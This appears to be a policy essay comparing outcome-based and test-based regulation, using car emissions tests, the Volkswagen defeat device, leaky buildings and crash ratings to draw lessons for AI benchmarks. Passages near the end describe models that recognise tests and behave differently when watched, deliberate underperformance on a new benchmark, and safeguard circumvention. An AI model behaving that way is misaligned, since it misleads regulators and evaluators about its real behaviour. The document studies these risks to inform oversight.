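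Lower injury rates for automated cars don't directly show that the cars cause fewer deaths. That conclusion assumes that whatever prevents minor crashes also prevents fatal ones. The assumption is plausible, but an automated car might avoid nearly all the small mistakes people make and still fail badly in a rare situation that a person would handle. An injury rate is therefore also a proxy, and it may disagree with the death rate just as two benchmarks may disagree with each other.

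Software updates complicate the count, as they did with Virginia's test results. A regulator would never finish the count if it restarted after every update, but it would miss a bad update if it never restarted. So it would have to judge how similar the old and new versions were, probably by giving both the same tests.

### Catastrophes that a regulator can't wait to count

The method does not work for catastrophes. Suppose a legislature would accept no more than a 1 percent chance per year that an AI model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. By the same formula, it would take about 300 years without an attack to show that the risk was that low. Thirty models in use for ten years each would provide 300 model-years of evidence, but that evidence wouldn't be independent, because many developers use similar data and methods, and an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards.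 A decade without an attack also wouldn't show that the next, more capable model was safe.

If the attack did happen, regulators would get their evidence too late to help the victims. The National Academies conclude that relying only on liability and penalties after the event may be unacceptable when the harm could be catastrophic. Coglianese and colleagues report that regulators have to predict performance for rare disasters because they can't measure it directly. They warn that companies may come to believe their own favourable predictions, which one expert called "legitimate self-delusion".

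Supporters of outcome-based rules can answer that disasters usually have precursors. May describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks precursors to meltdowns, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and safety systems that are out of service. An AI regulator could similarly count the times a model got around its safeguards or gave a user dangerous instructions, using the incident reports that some AI laws already require.

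Precursors help most when experts understand how a small failure leads to a large one. Nuclear engineers know a good deal about how a reactor overheats. But nobody has seen the whole sequence of events by which an AI model escapes human control, so a regulator can't be sure it is counting the right ones. Even for reactors, the indicators didn't replace inspection. Inspectors still spent about 5,000 hours a year on routine checks at a typical two-reactor plant, and security and emergency planning remained extremely hard to measure.

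### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building reform of 1991 shows what can go wrong when a law specifies results but nobody checks them properly. The old rules were expensive to follow and left little room for cheaper methods. The new Building Act set broad objectives, such as protecting health and safety, and let builders decide how to meet them. Local councils or private certifiers would confirm that a building complied, but the Act didn't require inspections during construction and gave owners no specific legal protection against defects.

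Many builders used the freedom to install new kinds of exterior cladding that let water in. Symptoms appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national crisis only in 2002, after a series of articles in the *New Zealand Herald*. By then, builders had been using the methods for years. As many as 18,000 homes were reportedly affected, along with many apartment buildings.

The people responsible often could not pay. The expected repair costs forced several major Auckland building firms into receivership. Private certifiers could not legally work without insurance, so when insurers stopped covering them, firms including the city's second-largest went out of business. Owners sued the local councils instead, so part of the cost moved from the builders to the public.

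The case is weaker evidence against outcome-based regulation than it first appears. Before anyone moved in, certifiers had to predict whether an unfamiliar wall would stay dry, and they had no approved method for doing so. The code also lacked a performance objective for shelter. Developers could avoid a strict council by hiring a private certifier or building elsewhere, which led to what May calls a "race to the bottom". These are failures of testing and supervision. Making builders pay for every leak, backed by money set aside in advance, might have worked much better.

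May also points out that similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until the code was updated. He therefore blames New Zealand's trust in the market and its reluctance to pay for oversight more than the decision to regulate by performance. Both official inquiries reached a similar view and recommended keeping the performance-based approach.

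The delay would be at least as serious for AI. A house that leaks after five years can still be repaired, and inspectors can examine any similar houses its builder put up. An AI developer may have replaced its model several times in five years. A regulator could still punish the company for the old model, but it might learn little from the finding about the model in use.

### Attribution, under-reporting and empty pockets

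A law that regulates outcomes has to connect each harm to a cause, which is difficult when an AI system makes a common harm slightly more common. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 teenagers would harm themselves in a year without a recommendation algorithm, and 12 do so with it. The algorithm causes two of the 12 cases, so in any one case it probably wasn't the cause. If a court required each family to prove that the algorithm probably caused their child's harm, it would reject every claim, even though the company's algorithm caused a sixth of the cases.

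A regulator can avoid this problem by acting on the overall rate, provided it has a fair comparison group. A legislature can also decide in advance who will be responsible for a harm. The Automated Vehicles Act makes one company responsible for each vehicle. That company can avoid a fine for a traffic offence if a separate licensed operator's failure was the whole cause, but it can't avoid one by blaming a sensor supplier. This approach works because a vehicle has an owner and a location. It would be much harder to apply to a model that anybody can download, change and run in private.

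Under-reporting can also make the most honest company look the most dangerous. If one company causes 100 incidents and reports 90 percent of them, while another causes 150 and reports half, the official figures are 90 and 75. Fines for reported incidents would make this worse by giving companies a reason to report fewer of them.

The usual remedy is to collect evidence from people who don't work for the company. The Act lets the government require reports from police and local authorities, and insurance claims provide another check. Coglianese and Crum suggest copying US aviation, where people can anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots. These sources are good at finding crashes, but much less likely to reveal that a chatbot gave somebody bad medical advice, or that a hiring tool rejected a good candidate who never learned why.

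Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer with £50 million in assets releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing £1 billion in damage. The expected damage is £10 million, but the company's expected loss is only £500,000, because it can't lose more than it has. If a £2 million safeguard would remove the risk, the public would want the company to buy it, but the company would save money by going without. The National Academies add that companies may underestimate their liability because they don't believe an accident will happen.

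A legislature can require companies to have enough capital or insurance before they start. The Automated Vehicles Act moves toward this by making "good financial standing" one of the aims for any company responsible for a vehicle. Compulsory insurance goes further, since an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to demand safeguards. But New Zealand's certifiers lost their insurance when the claims arrived. An insurer also has to set its price before it knows the outcomes, so for a new AI model with no record of claims, it would probably start by asking for test results.

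## Whether a test stays accurate once the law relies on it: vehicle emissions

Regulators and insurers who can't wait for outcomes use tests instead, so it matters whether a test stays accurate once companies gain or lose money on the result. Car emissions are the best-documented case. For decades, the EU has based legal requirements on a named laboratory test, and researchers have compared the test's results with fuel use on the road for more than a million cars.

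### How the old laboratory test drifted from the road

The EU last amended its old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in the 1990s and began to replace it in 2017. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes while instruments measured the exhaust. Every car followed the same pattern, so the results were easy to reproduce and compare.

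The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as the air and the road would. Engineers approximate that resistance at speed *v* as

*f*₀ + *f*₁*v* + *f*₂*v*².

The manufacturer measured the three road-load coefficients and submitted them for the test. If they were too low, the engine did less work in the laboratory than on the road, and the official figure was also too low.

In 2009, the EU set limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. Official emissions had been falling by about 1 percent a year, and they now fell by about 3 percent. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine test drives for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Their study is part of a series by the International Council on Clean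 Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation. It defines the gap as

(real-world CO₂ − official CO₂) / official CO₂.

| Year | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2014 | 38% |
| 2015 | 42% |
| 2016 | 42% |
| 2017 | 39% |

The figures for 2001 and 2017 come from Tietge and colleagues, and the others come from earlier editions. Just Auto reported the 2011 figure, the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT* the 2014 figure, ICCT (2016) the 2015 figure, and ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) the 2016 figure. Later data lowered the 2016 figure to about 40 percent. Each edition used slightly different data, so changes of a few points mean little.

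The official average fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. Adding the gap to each figure gives about 184 and 165 grams. Emissions fell by 30 percent in the official figures but by only about 10 percent on the road, so roughly two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur in actual driving. Tietge and colleagues estimate that an average driver spent about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figures implied.

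Road measurements depend on conditions too. The Spanish website km77.com found a gap of 48 percent for 2017 models when its driver went at up to 170 km/h, and 24 percent when he kept to Spain's general speed limits and set off later, in heavier traffic. The two groups contained different cars, but for the 20 cars he drove both ways, the gap shrank by an average of 18 percentage points. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on who is driving and how fast. It is more certain that the gap grew, because all 15 data sources showed it.

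The 2009 limits probably caused much of that growth. According to the ICCT, the gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015. It tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, and it stopped growing once manufacturers had met their 2015 targets. But the gap was already growing before 2009, and other changes contributed to the plateau, such as falling sales of diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps.

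### Lawful tuning

Most of the gap can be explained without fraud. Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributed more than half of it to tolerances and flexibilities in the test procedure. Another attributed more than a third to road-load coefficients, which independent organisations measured as higher than manufacturers did. The two estimates may overlap.

The rules had many small allowances. For example, testers left the air conditioning off, and a manufacturer could declare a figure up to 4 percent below the measured one. Ten adjustments that each lower the result by 2 percent, none of which looks like cheating, compound to lower it by 18 percent, so the unadjusted result is 22 percent higher than the adjusted one.

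Some tuning also helped drivers. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car is stationary, saves fuel in real traffic, but it saved more on the NEDC because that test included a lot of standing still. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to fit one even if another device at the same price would have saved their customers more fuel.

A regulator can't easily punish a company for using the test's own allowances, so the remedy for lawful tuning is a better test. Fraud calls for an investigation, and investigators are unlikely to find evidence of it by looking in the laboratory where the company cheated on the test.

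### Volkswagen and the second instrument

US law limits cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to health, and bans "defeat devices" that bypass a car's emission controls. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers at West Virginia University measured the on-road emissions of three officially certified diesel cars. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the official US test cycle in a state laboratory.

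| Car | Laboratory result, as a multiple of the limit | Road result, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Vehicle B | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| Vehicle C | No result reported | 1 or less, but about 10 on a hilly route |

Vehicle A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Emissions should have been lower on the road, because the road tests started with a warm engine and cold engines normally emit more. None of the cars showed a fault code. Vehicle C's results suggest that a diesel car could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

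The road results also depended on the route. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, Vehicle B's emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. This car could have passed a road test confined to level motorways.

Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and warned against generalising from three cars. An article in the university's WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), later identified Vehicles A and B as Volkswagens. Regulators could not tell from the two tests why the results conflicted, but the conflict gave them a reason to ask. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator demanded an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen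 admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration, intended to run only during certification tests.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 US cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had such software, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal use. Volkswagen agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement in 2016. In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil cases.

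Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the software, however many cars the regulators tried. The project that used the second instrument exposed it cheaply, under a contract that Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put at about $69,000. But the project came five years after the first of these cars went on sale, and a research organisation, not the regulator, paid for it. One week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices in its own compliance programme.

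### A new cycle and a fuel meter in every car

Between 2017 and 2020, the EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a longer, faster cycle and stricter rules for preparing the car. The ICCT had predicted in 2015 that the WLTP would cut the gap roughly in half but might contain new loopholes.

The improvement was larger than that. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, tracked the gap using German drivers' fuel logs from Spritmonitor.de. By this measure, the gap peaked at about 37 percent under the old test, for cars registered in 2016. Under the new test, it was 11 to 12 percent for cars registered from 2021 to 2023, though it was rising slowly.

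The EU no longer has to rely on volunteers for such figures. Since 2021, new cars have had to record how much fuel they use and how far they travel. Manufacturers collect the readings, mainly during repairs and maintenance, and national governments have also collected them at inspections since 2023. The European Environment Agency reports that the latest data cover 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024.

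For petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars, the meters show a gap of 18 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2023, well above the figure from drivers' logs. Spritmonitor.de has few company cars, which probably explains part of the difference. The result also depends on how researchers average the readings. For 2023, the gap is 19 percent if each type of car is weighted by its sales, and nearly 23 percent if every reading counts equally. Readings had arrived for only 13 percent of that year's cars. The rise of one percentage point is therefore weak evidence that companies have learned to beat the new test.

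The EU also changed what a manufacturer risks by understating its cars' emissions. According to the European Commission, national authorities must now test cars already in use to check their official values. Any deviation they find can be applied to far more cars than the one they tested. In a decision of August 2026, the European Commission (2026) added such a deviation to the official emissions of every car in the same family that the manufacturer had registered in 2024.

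The fuel data could eventually correct the limits themselves. If the gap grows from *g*₀ to *g*₁, a limit *L* has to fall to

*L*(1 + *g*₀) / (1 + *g*₁)

to keep real emissions the same. With a gap that grows from 18 to 24 percent, a limit of 100 grams would fall to about 95. A company would then gain nothing from tuning its cars to the test, because a wider gap would bring a stricter limit. EU law requires the Commission to assess such a mechanism by the end of 2026 for use from 2030, and Díaz and colleagues argue that it could start in 2027.

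### Plug-in hybrids

The new test has failed badly for plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that the owner can charge. Their official figure depends heavily on an assumption about drivers. The "utility factor", *U*, is the share of the distance that the car is assumed to cover mainly on its battery. If the car emits *E*₁ grams per kilometre in that mode and *E*₂ once the battery is empty, its official emissions are

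*UE*₁ + (1 − *U*)*E*₂.

Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 180 grams on its engine. With a utility factor of 85 percent, its official figure is 27 grams. If its owners rarely charge it and cover only 25 percent of the distance on electricity, it really emits 135 grams, five times as much.

A bigger battery can widen the gap. If it raises the utility factor to 90 percent, the official figure falls to 18 grams. But if owners drive no more on electricity than before, the car still emits 135 grams, now seven and a half times the official figure.

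The gap between official and real emissions from plug-in hybrids has also widened across Europe. The campaign group T&E reports that their average electric range grew by 25 percent between cars registered in 2021 and those registered in 2023. Official emissions fell by 26 percent, while real emissions rose by 5 percent. Díaz and colleagues found that the gap grew from 265 to 401 percent over the same period. For cars registered in 2024, T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives an official average of 24 grams and a real one of 145.

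Percentages exaggerate the trend, because any gap looks enormous next to an official figure close to zero. In grams, the gap grew from 110 for 2023 cars to 121 for 2024 cars, according to T&E, which is still a large error. On the road, plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 percent less than conventional cars, while their official figures suggested a far bigger saving.

The error also makes the EU's overall progress look greater than it was. Díaz and colleagues estimate that, excluding zero-emission cars, average official emissions fell by 16 percent between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 1 percent.

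The EU had planned to correct the utility factor in steps, with one step due on November 29, 2026. In March, the European car and supplier industries wrote to the Commission's president about *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). On November 28, the Commission proposed postponing the update until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission said the delay would encourage longer ranges and give manufacturers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids. Parliament and the member states may still object.

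The industrial case for the delay is that European manufacturers face growing competition from cheaper Chinese cars. But the delay keeps an assumption that the EU's own data contradict, and keeps it for the cars with the longest ranges, which get the highest utility factors. Better measurement revealed the error within a few years, but that was not enough to get it fixed.

### Moving a limit from one test to another

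A car usually has higher official emissions under the WLTP than under the NEDC, so keeping the same limit would have made the law stricter. The regulation, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, set a fleet-wide target of 95 grams from 2020 and switched to the new procedure for measuring it in 2021. Each manufacturer's new target depended on its own results in 2020, when its cars had figures under both tests:

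new target = WLTP average × (NEDC target / NEDC average).

A manufacturer with a 2020 average of 100 grams under the old test and 120 under the new one, and an old target of 95, would get a new target of 114 grams. If it declared 126 grams under the new test instead of 120, its target would rise to 119.7 for the same cars. The old test still decided whether a manufacturer complied in 2020, so declaring a high figure under the new test did it little harm under this law.

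In 2018, the Commission found signs that manufacturers were inflating the baseline for future emissions cuts. The values they declared under the WLTP were on average about 4.5 percent higher than those measured in the same tests. The EU's 2019 regulation therefore used measured values as the baseline for the cuts required from 2025.

An AI regulator that used linear equating to convert a pass mark from an old benchmark to a new one would face the same problem. If it announced the method in advance, developers might deliberately underperform on the new test. The regulator could avoid this by running both tests itself on models that developers had already released.

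### A road test that changed the limit

The EU also began to test NOx on the road. Its law limited new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre, but portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, and manufacturers wanted time to adapt. In 2016, the Commission therefore allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the limit (168 milligrams) in road tests. The allowance was to fall to 1.5 times the limit (120 milligrams) a few years later.

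Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the allowance, and the EU's General Court annulled it in December 2018. Parliament and the member states had set the limit of 80 milligrams, and the Commission could decide only the details of testing. The court held that the Commission had in effect changed the limit by letting cars emit more than twice as much in the road test. It kept the allowance in force for a time so that the EU could replace it.

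The Commission appealed, as did Germany and Hungary. In 2019, the Commission also proposed that Parliament and the member states write the allowance into the law, which would have removed the objection to its powers. Parliament voted to reduce the allowance and phase it out. In January 2022, the EU's Court of Justice overturned the annulment. It held that the cities had no right to bring the case because they could still restrict traffic on their own streets, so the rule did not directly affect their legal position. The court did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. In 2023, the Commission cut the allowance to 1.1 times the limit, or 88 milligrams.

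Some allowance was reasonable because portable instruments have measurement error. If an instrument has a standard error of 10 percent, a car that emits exactly the 80-milligram limit will fail half of its road tests with no margin, and about one in 40 with a margin of two standard errors, or 20 percent. But the first allowance let cars emit 2.1 times the limit. That margin of 110 percent would equal two standard errors only if the instrument's standard error were 55 percent, so most of it must have been meant to give manufacturers time.

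A regulator could change the limit in an AI law in the same way by choosing the questions for a refusal test. The people a lenient test put at risk might have no more right to challenge it than the three cities did.

### Two US tests for one car

The United States has avoided some of these problems by leaving its compliance test almost unchanged. A static reference in the fuel-economy statute requires the EPA to test passenger cars with the procedures it used for the 1975 model year, or with others that give comparable results. For the showroom label, the EPA uses a newer method that also accounts for faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather. A car that counts as 40 miles per gallon for compliance might show about 30 on its label.

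A car can reasonably have two fuel economy figures, one for buyers and one for the law. Buyers need a realistic estimate of their fuel costs. A legislature that wants cars to achieve 30 miles per gallon on the road can set the legal requirement at 40, as long as the ratio between the two figures stays the same. The EU's main problem under the NEDC was that this ratio kept changing. An old test also misses some real improvements, so US regulators had to add separate credits for technologies such as more efficient air conditioning.

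The compliance figure now has little force because Congress cut the civil penalty for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero in July 2025. The procedures still determine whether a manufacturer has met the standards.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a model of how AI benchmarks lose accuracy that also fits the history of the NEDC. They write a model's benchmark score as

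*q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*,

where *q* is its true quality, *ξ* is a systematic error, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the benchmark's validity. The systematic error, which repeating the test can't reduce, includes the effects of tuning and of test questions in the training data. The NEDC had little noise and a growing systematic error, so its results stayed reproducible as they became less accurate.

If tuning raised every company's score by the same amount, their ranking would not change. A public buyer could still use the scores to choose the best model, but a law with a fixed pass mark would become more lenient every year.

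*The Benchmark Ceiling* also explains why benchmarks wear out from progress alone. A question separates the leading models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and it loses value as developers become able to predict it. Esposito and Zhang express this as

*φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading models and *z*, from 0 to 1, is how predictable the question has become. The function *φ* is highest when *θ* equals *c*. A question of ideal difficulty with *z* at 0.6 keeps only 40 percent of its power to separate models. This is a theory, and the paper doesn't measure how quickly real benchmarks lose that power, but it cites documented cases of leaked test questions, including in GPT-4 and Llama 2.

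Car tests have no close equivalent to a leaked answer, because a car still had to drive the NEDC's speed pattern even though manufacturers always knew it. A language model that has memorised the answers to a mathematics test can score well without being able to solve a new problem. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing how evaluators write and score them. An unannounced route would also make it harder to tune a car for its test, but the results would be less comparable.

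Selective entry, in which a developer chooses which versions of a model to enter, is a closer parallel to vehicle emissions testing. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on it before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about two standard errors too high on average. Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. This is like a manufacturer sending a specially prepared car to the laboratory and selling customers a different one. A law can prevent this fairly easily by requiring the tester to use the released version and count every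 attempt.

Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that some advanced models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use and sometimes behave differently when they do. Like Volkswagen's cars, such models can do well in the laboratory and worse in ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this, which investigators could find, whereas a model may learn to do it in training without anybody intending it, and there may be no separate piece of code to find. A ban on defeat devices that required proof of intent would probably not cover such a model.

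A regulator could look for this behaviour the way the West Virginia engineers did, by comparing test results with results in use. With users' permission, it might replay their real requests and check whether the model handles them as it handled the official test. But for capabilities such as helping with a biological weapon, there are few legitimate requests to replay.

The comparison with cars is weakest on reference measurements, which AI benchmarks lack. CO₂ is a physical quantity, and a fuel meter can show how much a car emitted, whichever test it passed. Researchers still disagree about the size of the gap, but they can trace much of the disagreement to speed, traffic and the choice of cars. No physical measurement can settle a disagreement between two bias tests that define bias differently. Without a reference, an AI regulator can see that a benchmark's scores are rising but may be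 unable to tell how much of the rise is real.

The evidence from AI also comes mostly from commercial competition, since few laws yet attach a pass mark to a benchmark. Companies tune models to leaderboards because customers and investors look at the rankings. Legal penalties would increase the pressure to do this, but nobody has measured by how much. Car manufacturers already had commercial reasons to advertise low fuel consumption before 2009, but the gap between test results and real-world consumption grew much faster afterwards.

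AI regulators would also have less time. The NEDC's gap took 14 years to grow from 8 to 42 percent, and the EU needed another five years to move all new cars to the replacement test. Esposito and Zhang note that models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within 18 months of its release.

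## Whether conflicting tests can work side by side: crash tests

For decades, the EU relied on a single laboratory test of car emissions, whereas several organisations crash-test the same car models in different ways, and their results can conflict sharply. Even one organisation's tests can disagree. In 2012, four of 11 luxury cars got the lowest rating on a new frontal crash test, although all 11 had the highest rating on an older one from the same organisation. No court had to decide which result was right, and manufacturers soon began to redesign their cars.

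### Four layers of testing

Manufacturers may sell only cars that meet the market's mandatory safety standards. In the EU, a national authority approves each model before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test them later and order a recall. Three other programmes publish ratings, which inform buyers but can't keep a car off the market.

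| Programme | Who runs it | Main frontal crashes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Governments | Differ between markets | Nobody may sell a new car that fails |
| US star ratings | NHTSA | Full width of the front into a rigid wall at 35 mph | The window sticker must show the stars |
| IIHS ratings | The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund | 40 percent of the front into a barrier that crumples, or 25 percent into a rigid one, both at 40 mph | None |
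| Euro NCAP stars | The European New Car Assessment Programme, which governments, motoring clubs and insurers support | Half of the front into an oncoming trolley, and the full width into a wall | None |

All three rating programmes also test side impacts. NHTSA rates rollover resistance as well, and Euro NCAP scores how well a car protects pedestrians it hits.

The ratings often require more than the law. When NHTSA began the test programme behind today's star ratings in the late 1970s, it crashed cars at 35 mph, while the compulsory frontal test was at 30 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the faster crash had 1.36 times as much energy, or (35/30)². *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) describes a similar difference for roofs. To earn a "good" rating from IIHS, a roof had to withstand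 a force of four times the car's weight. A roof that only just met the updated federal standard would have rated "marginal", the second-lowest of the four grades. These two results are compatible because the federal standard determines whether a company may sell the car, while the rating determines whether IIHS recommends its roof.

### A new test that most luxury cars failed

By 2012, almost every new car had a good rating on IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits the barrier. According to InvestorPlace's *Luxury Cars Don’t Score So Hot on New Frontal Crash Test*, IIHS's president said nearly every new car also did well in the government's frontal tests. More than 10,000 people a year were still dying in frontal crashes.

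IIHS looked at crashes that had killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings. In about a quarter of them, only a corner of the car had struck the other vehicle or object, so IIHS designed the "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier five feet tall. The barrier misses most of the structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes, so the impact can push the wheel and other parts towards the driver.

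Claims Journal (2012) lists the first results:

| Rating | Models from 2012 |
|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
| Acceptable | Infiniti G |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
| Poor | Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS, Audi A4, Lexus ES 350 |

The older test did not reveal this order because all 11 cars had the same rating on it. Both tests were sound, but they represented different crashes, and a car could do well in one and badly in the other. Averaging their results would have hidden the weakness the new test was meant to find.

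Manufacturers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about 10 percent of the vehicles IIHS tested at the start were rated good and 40 percent were rated poor. By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good.

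### Stronger on one side only

Some of those changes protected only the driver. In 2016, IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. If it had rated them on the second crash, one would have been good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The worst was the 2015 Toyota RAV4, whose ratings differed as follows:

| Part of the front that hits the barrier | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
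|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | Good | Good |
| 25 percent | Good | Poor |

The RAV4's structure came up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's in the equivalent crash. The passenger's door also opened, which could let a person be thrown out. When engineers removed the RAV4's bumper cover, they could see that its two sides had different structures. But two other SUVs looked symmetrical, and their structures still came much further in on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used thicker or stronger material near the driver. IIHS understood the physics well but still had to crash the cars to find these differences in protection.

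The RAV4 did well on both sides in the 40 percent crash because Toyota and its competitors sell many of the same models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there crash the right-hand side. Only IIHS ran the 25 percent test, so manufacturers had no reason to strengthen the passenger side for it. Testing in several countries had protected American passengers in one kind of crash, though nobody had planned it.

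The manufacturers had tuned their cars to a test, as they had with emissions, but this time the tuning did protect drivers. IIHS had even encouraged companies to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in US frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who saw a "good" rating would not have known that it did not cover passengers.

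IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017. For 2018, its top award required a good or acceptable result, and five of the seven small SUVs in a new round of tests earned a good rating, according to FenderBender (2018). An AI regulator could use the same kind of check. For example, if developers have improved their models' refusals in English, the regulator could test equivalent requests in another language, or spread them over several messages, and see whether the improvement remains.

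### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

When two crash tests disagree, researchers can compare both with deaths on the road. The US Congress ordered such a check of NHTSA's crash tests in a spending law for fiscal year 1992. NHTSA (1994) reported a statistically significant correlation between its test results and belted drivers' risk of dying in head-on collisions. The analysis used 396 collisions in which both cars matched models that NHTSA had tested. Belted drivers of cars with good scores had a 15 to 25 percent lower risk of death than those in cars with poor scores.

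Comparing two cars in the same collision is useful because both drivers were in a crash of similar violence. It also shows why researchers have to adjust for weight. If two cars of mass *m*₁ and *m*₂ collide head-on at a closing speed of *V* and stay together, the first car's speed changes by

*V* × *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

If a car weighing 1,200 kg hits one weighing 1,800 kg at a closing speed of 100 km/h, the lighter car's speed changes by 60 km/h and the heavier car's by 40 km/h. In a barrier test, each car stops from its own speed, so the heavier car doesn't get this advantage. A small car with a good rating may therefore protect its driver less well than a large car with an acceptable one. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* recommends using death rates alongside IIHS ratings because the two measure different aspects of risk.

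Later studies produced very different effect sizes for different tests. In *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, Farmer (2005) examined IIHS's 40 percent test. In head-on crashes, a driver's odds of dying were 74 percent lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor, with a confidence interval of 28 to 91 percent. In all crashes between two similar vehicles, the odds were 34 percent lower, which was not statistically significant. In *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, Teoh and Lund (2011) found that drivers of vehicles rated good in the side test had a 70 percent lower risk of dying in side crashes than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

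The small overlap test had a weaker link with deaths. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) divided driver deaths by all police-recorded frontal crashes. They adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor, and drivers of vehicles rated acceptable were 11 percent less likely. The 5 percent figure for vehicles rated marginal could have been chance.

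Federal data don't identify small overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to include every kind of frontal crash, which may make the test look less useful than it is. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the rating made no difference to the rest, a 12 percent reduction overall would mean a 48 percent reduction in deaths from small overlap crashes. But good and acceptable vehicles had nearly identical results, so a law that accepted only good vehicles would exclude some that seem about as safe.

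Data from real crashes also support the European ratings. Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety*, used Swedish police records of about 202,000 two-car crashes and hospital reports of about 58,000 injuries. People in cars with five Euro NCAP stars had a 40 percent lower risk of fatal injury (plus or minus 16 points) than people in two-star cars, and a 42 percent lower risk of permanent impairment. An earlier study, Lie and Tingvall's *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks* (2002), found that the stars predicted severe and fatal injuries but had no significant link to minor ones.

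A test may also predict well for one kind of vehicle and badly for another. *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) summarises research from Virginia Commonwealth University, which found that the government's and IIHS's frontal tests both predicted driver deaths in cars but not in trucks. A regulator that had validated either test only on cars would have been wrong to rely on it for trucks. A regulator could make the same mistake with an AI benchmark that predicts chatbots' errors but not agents' errors.

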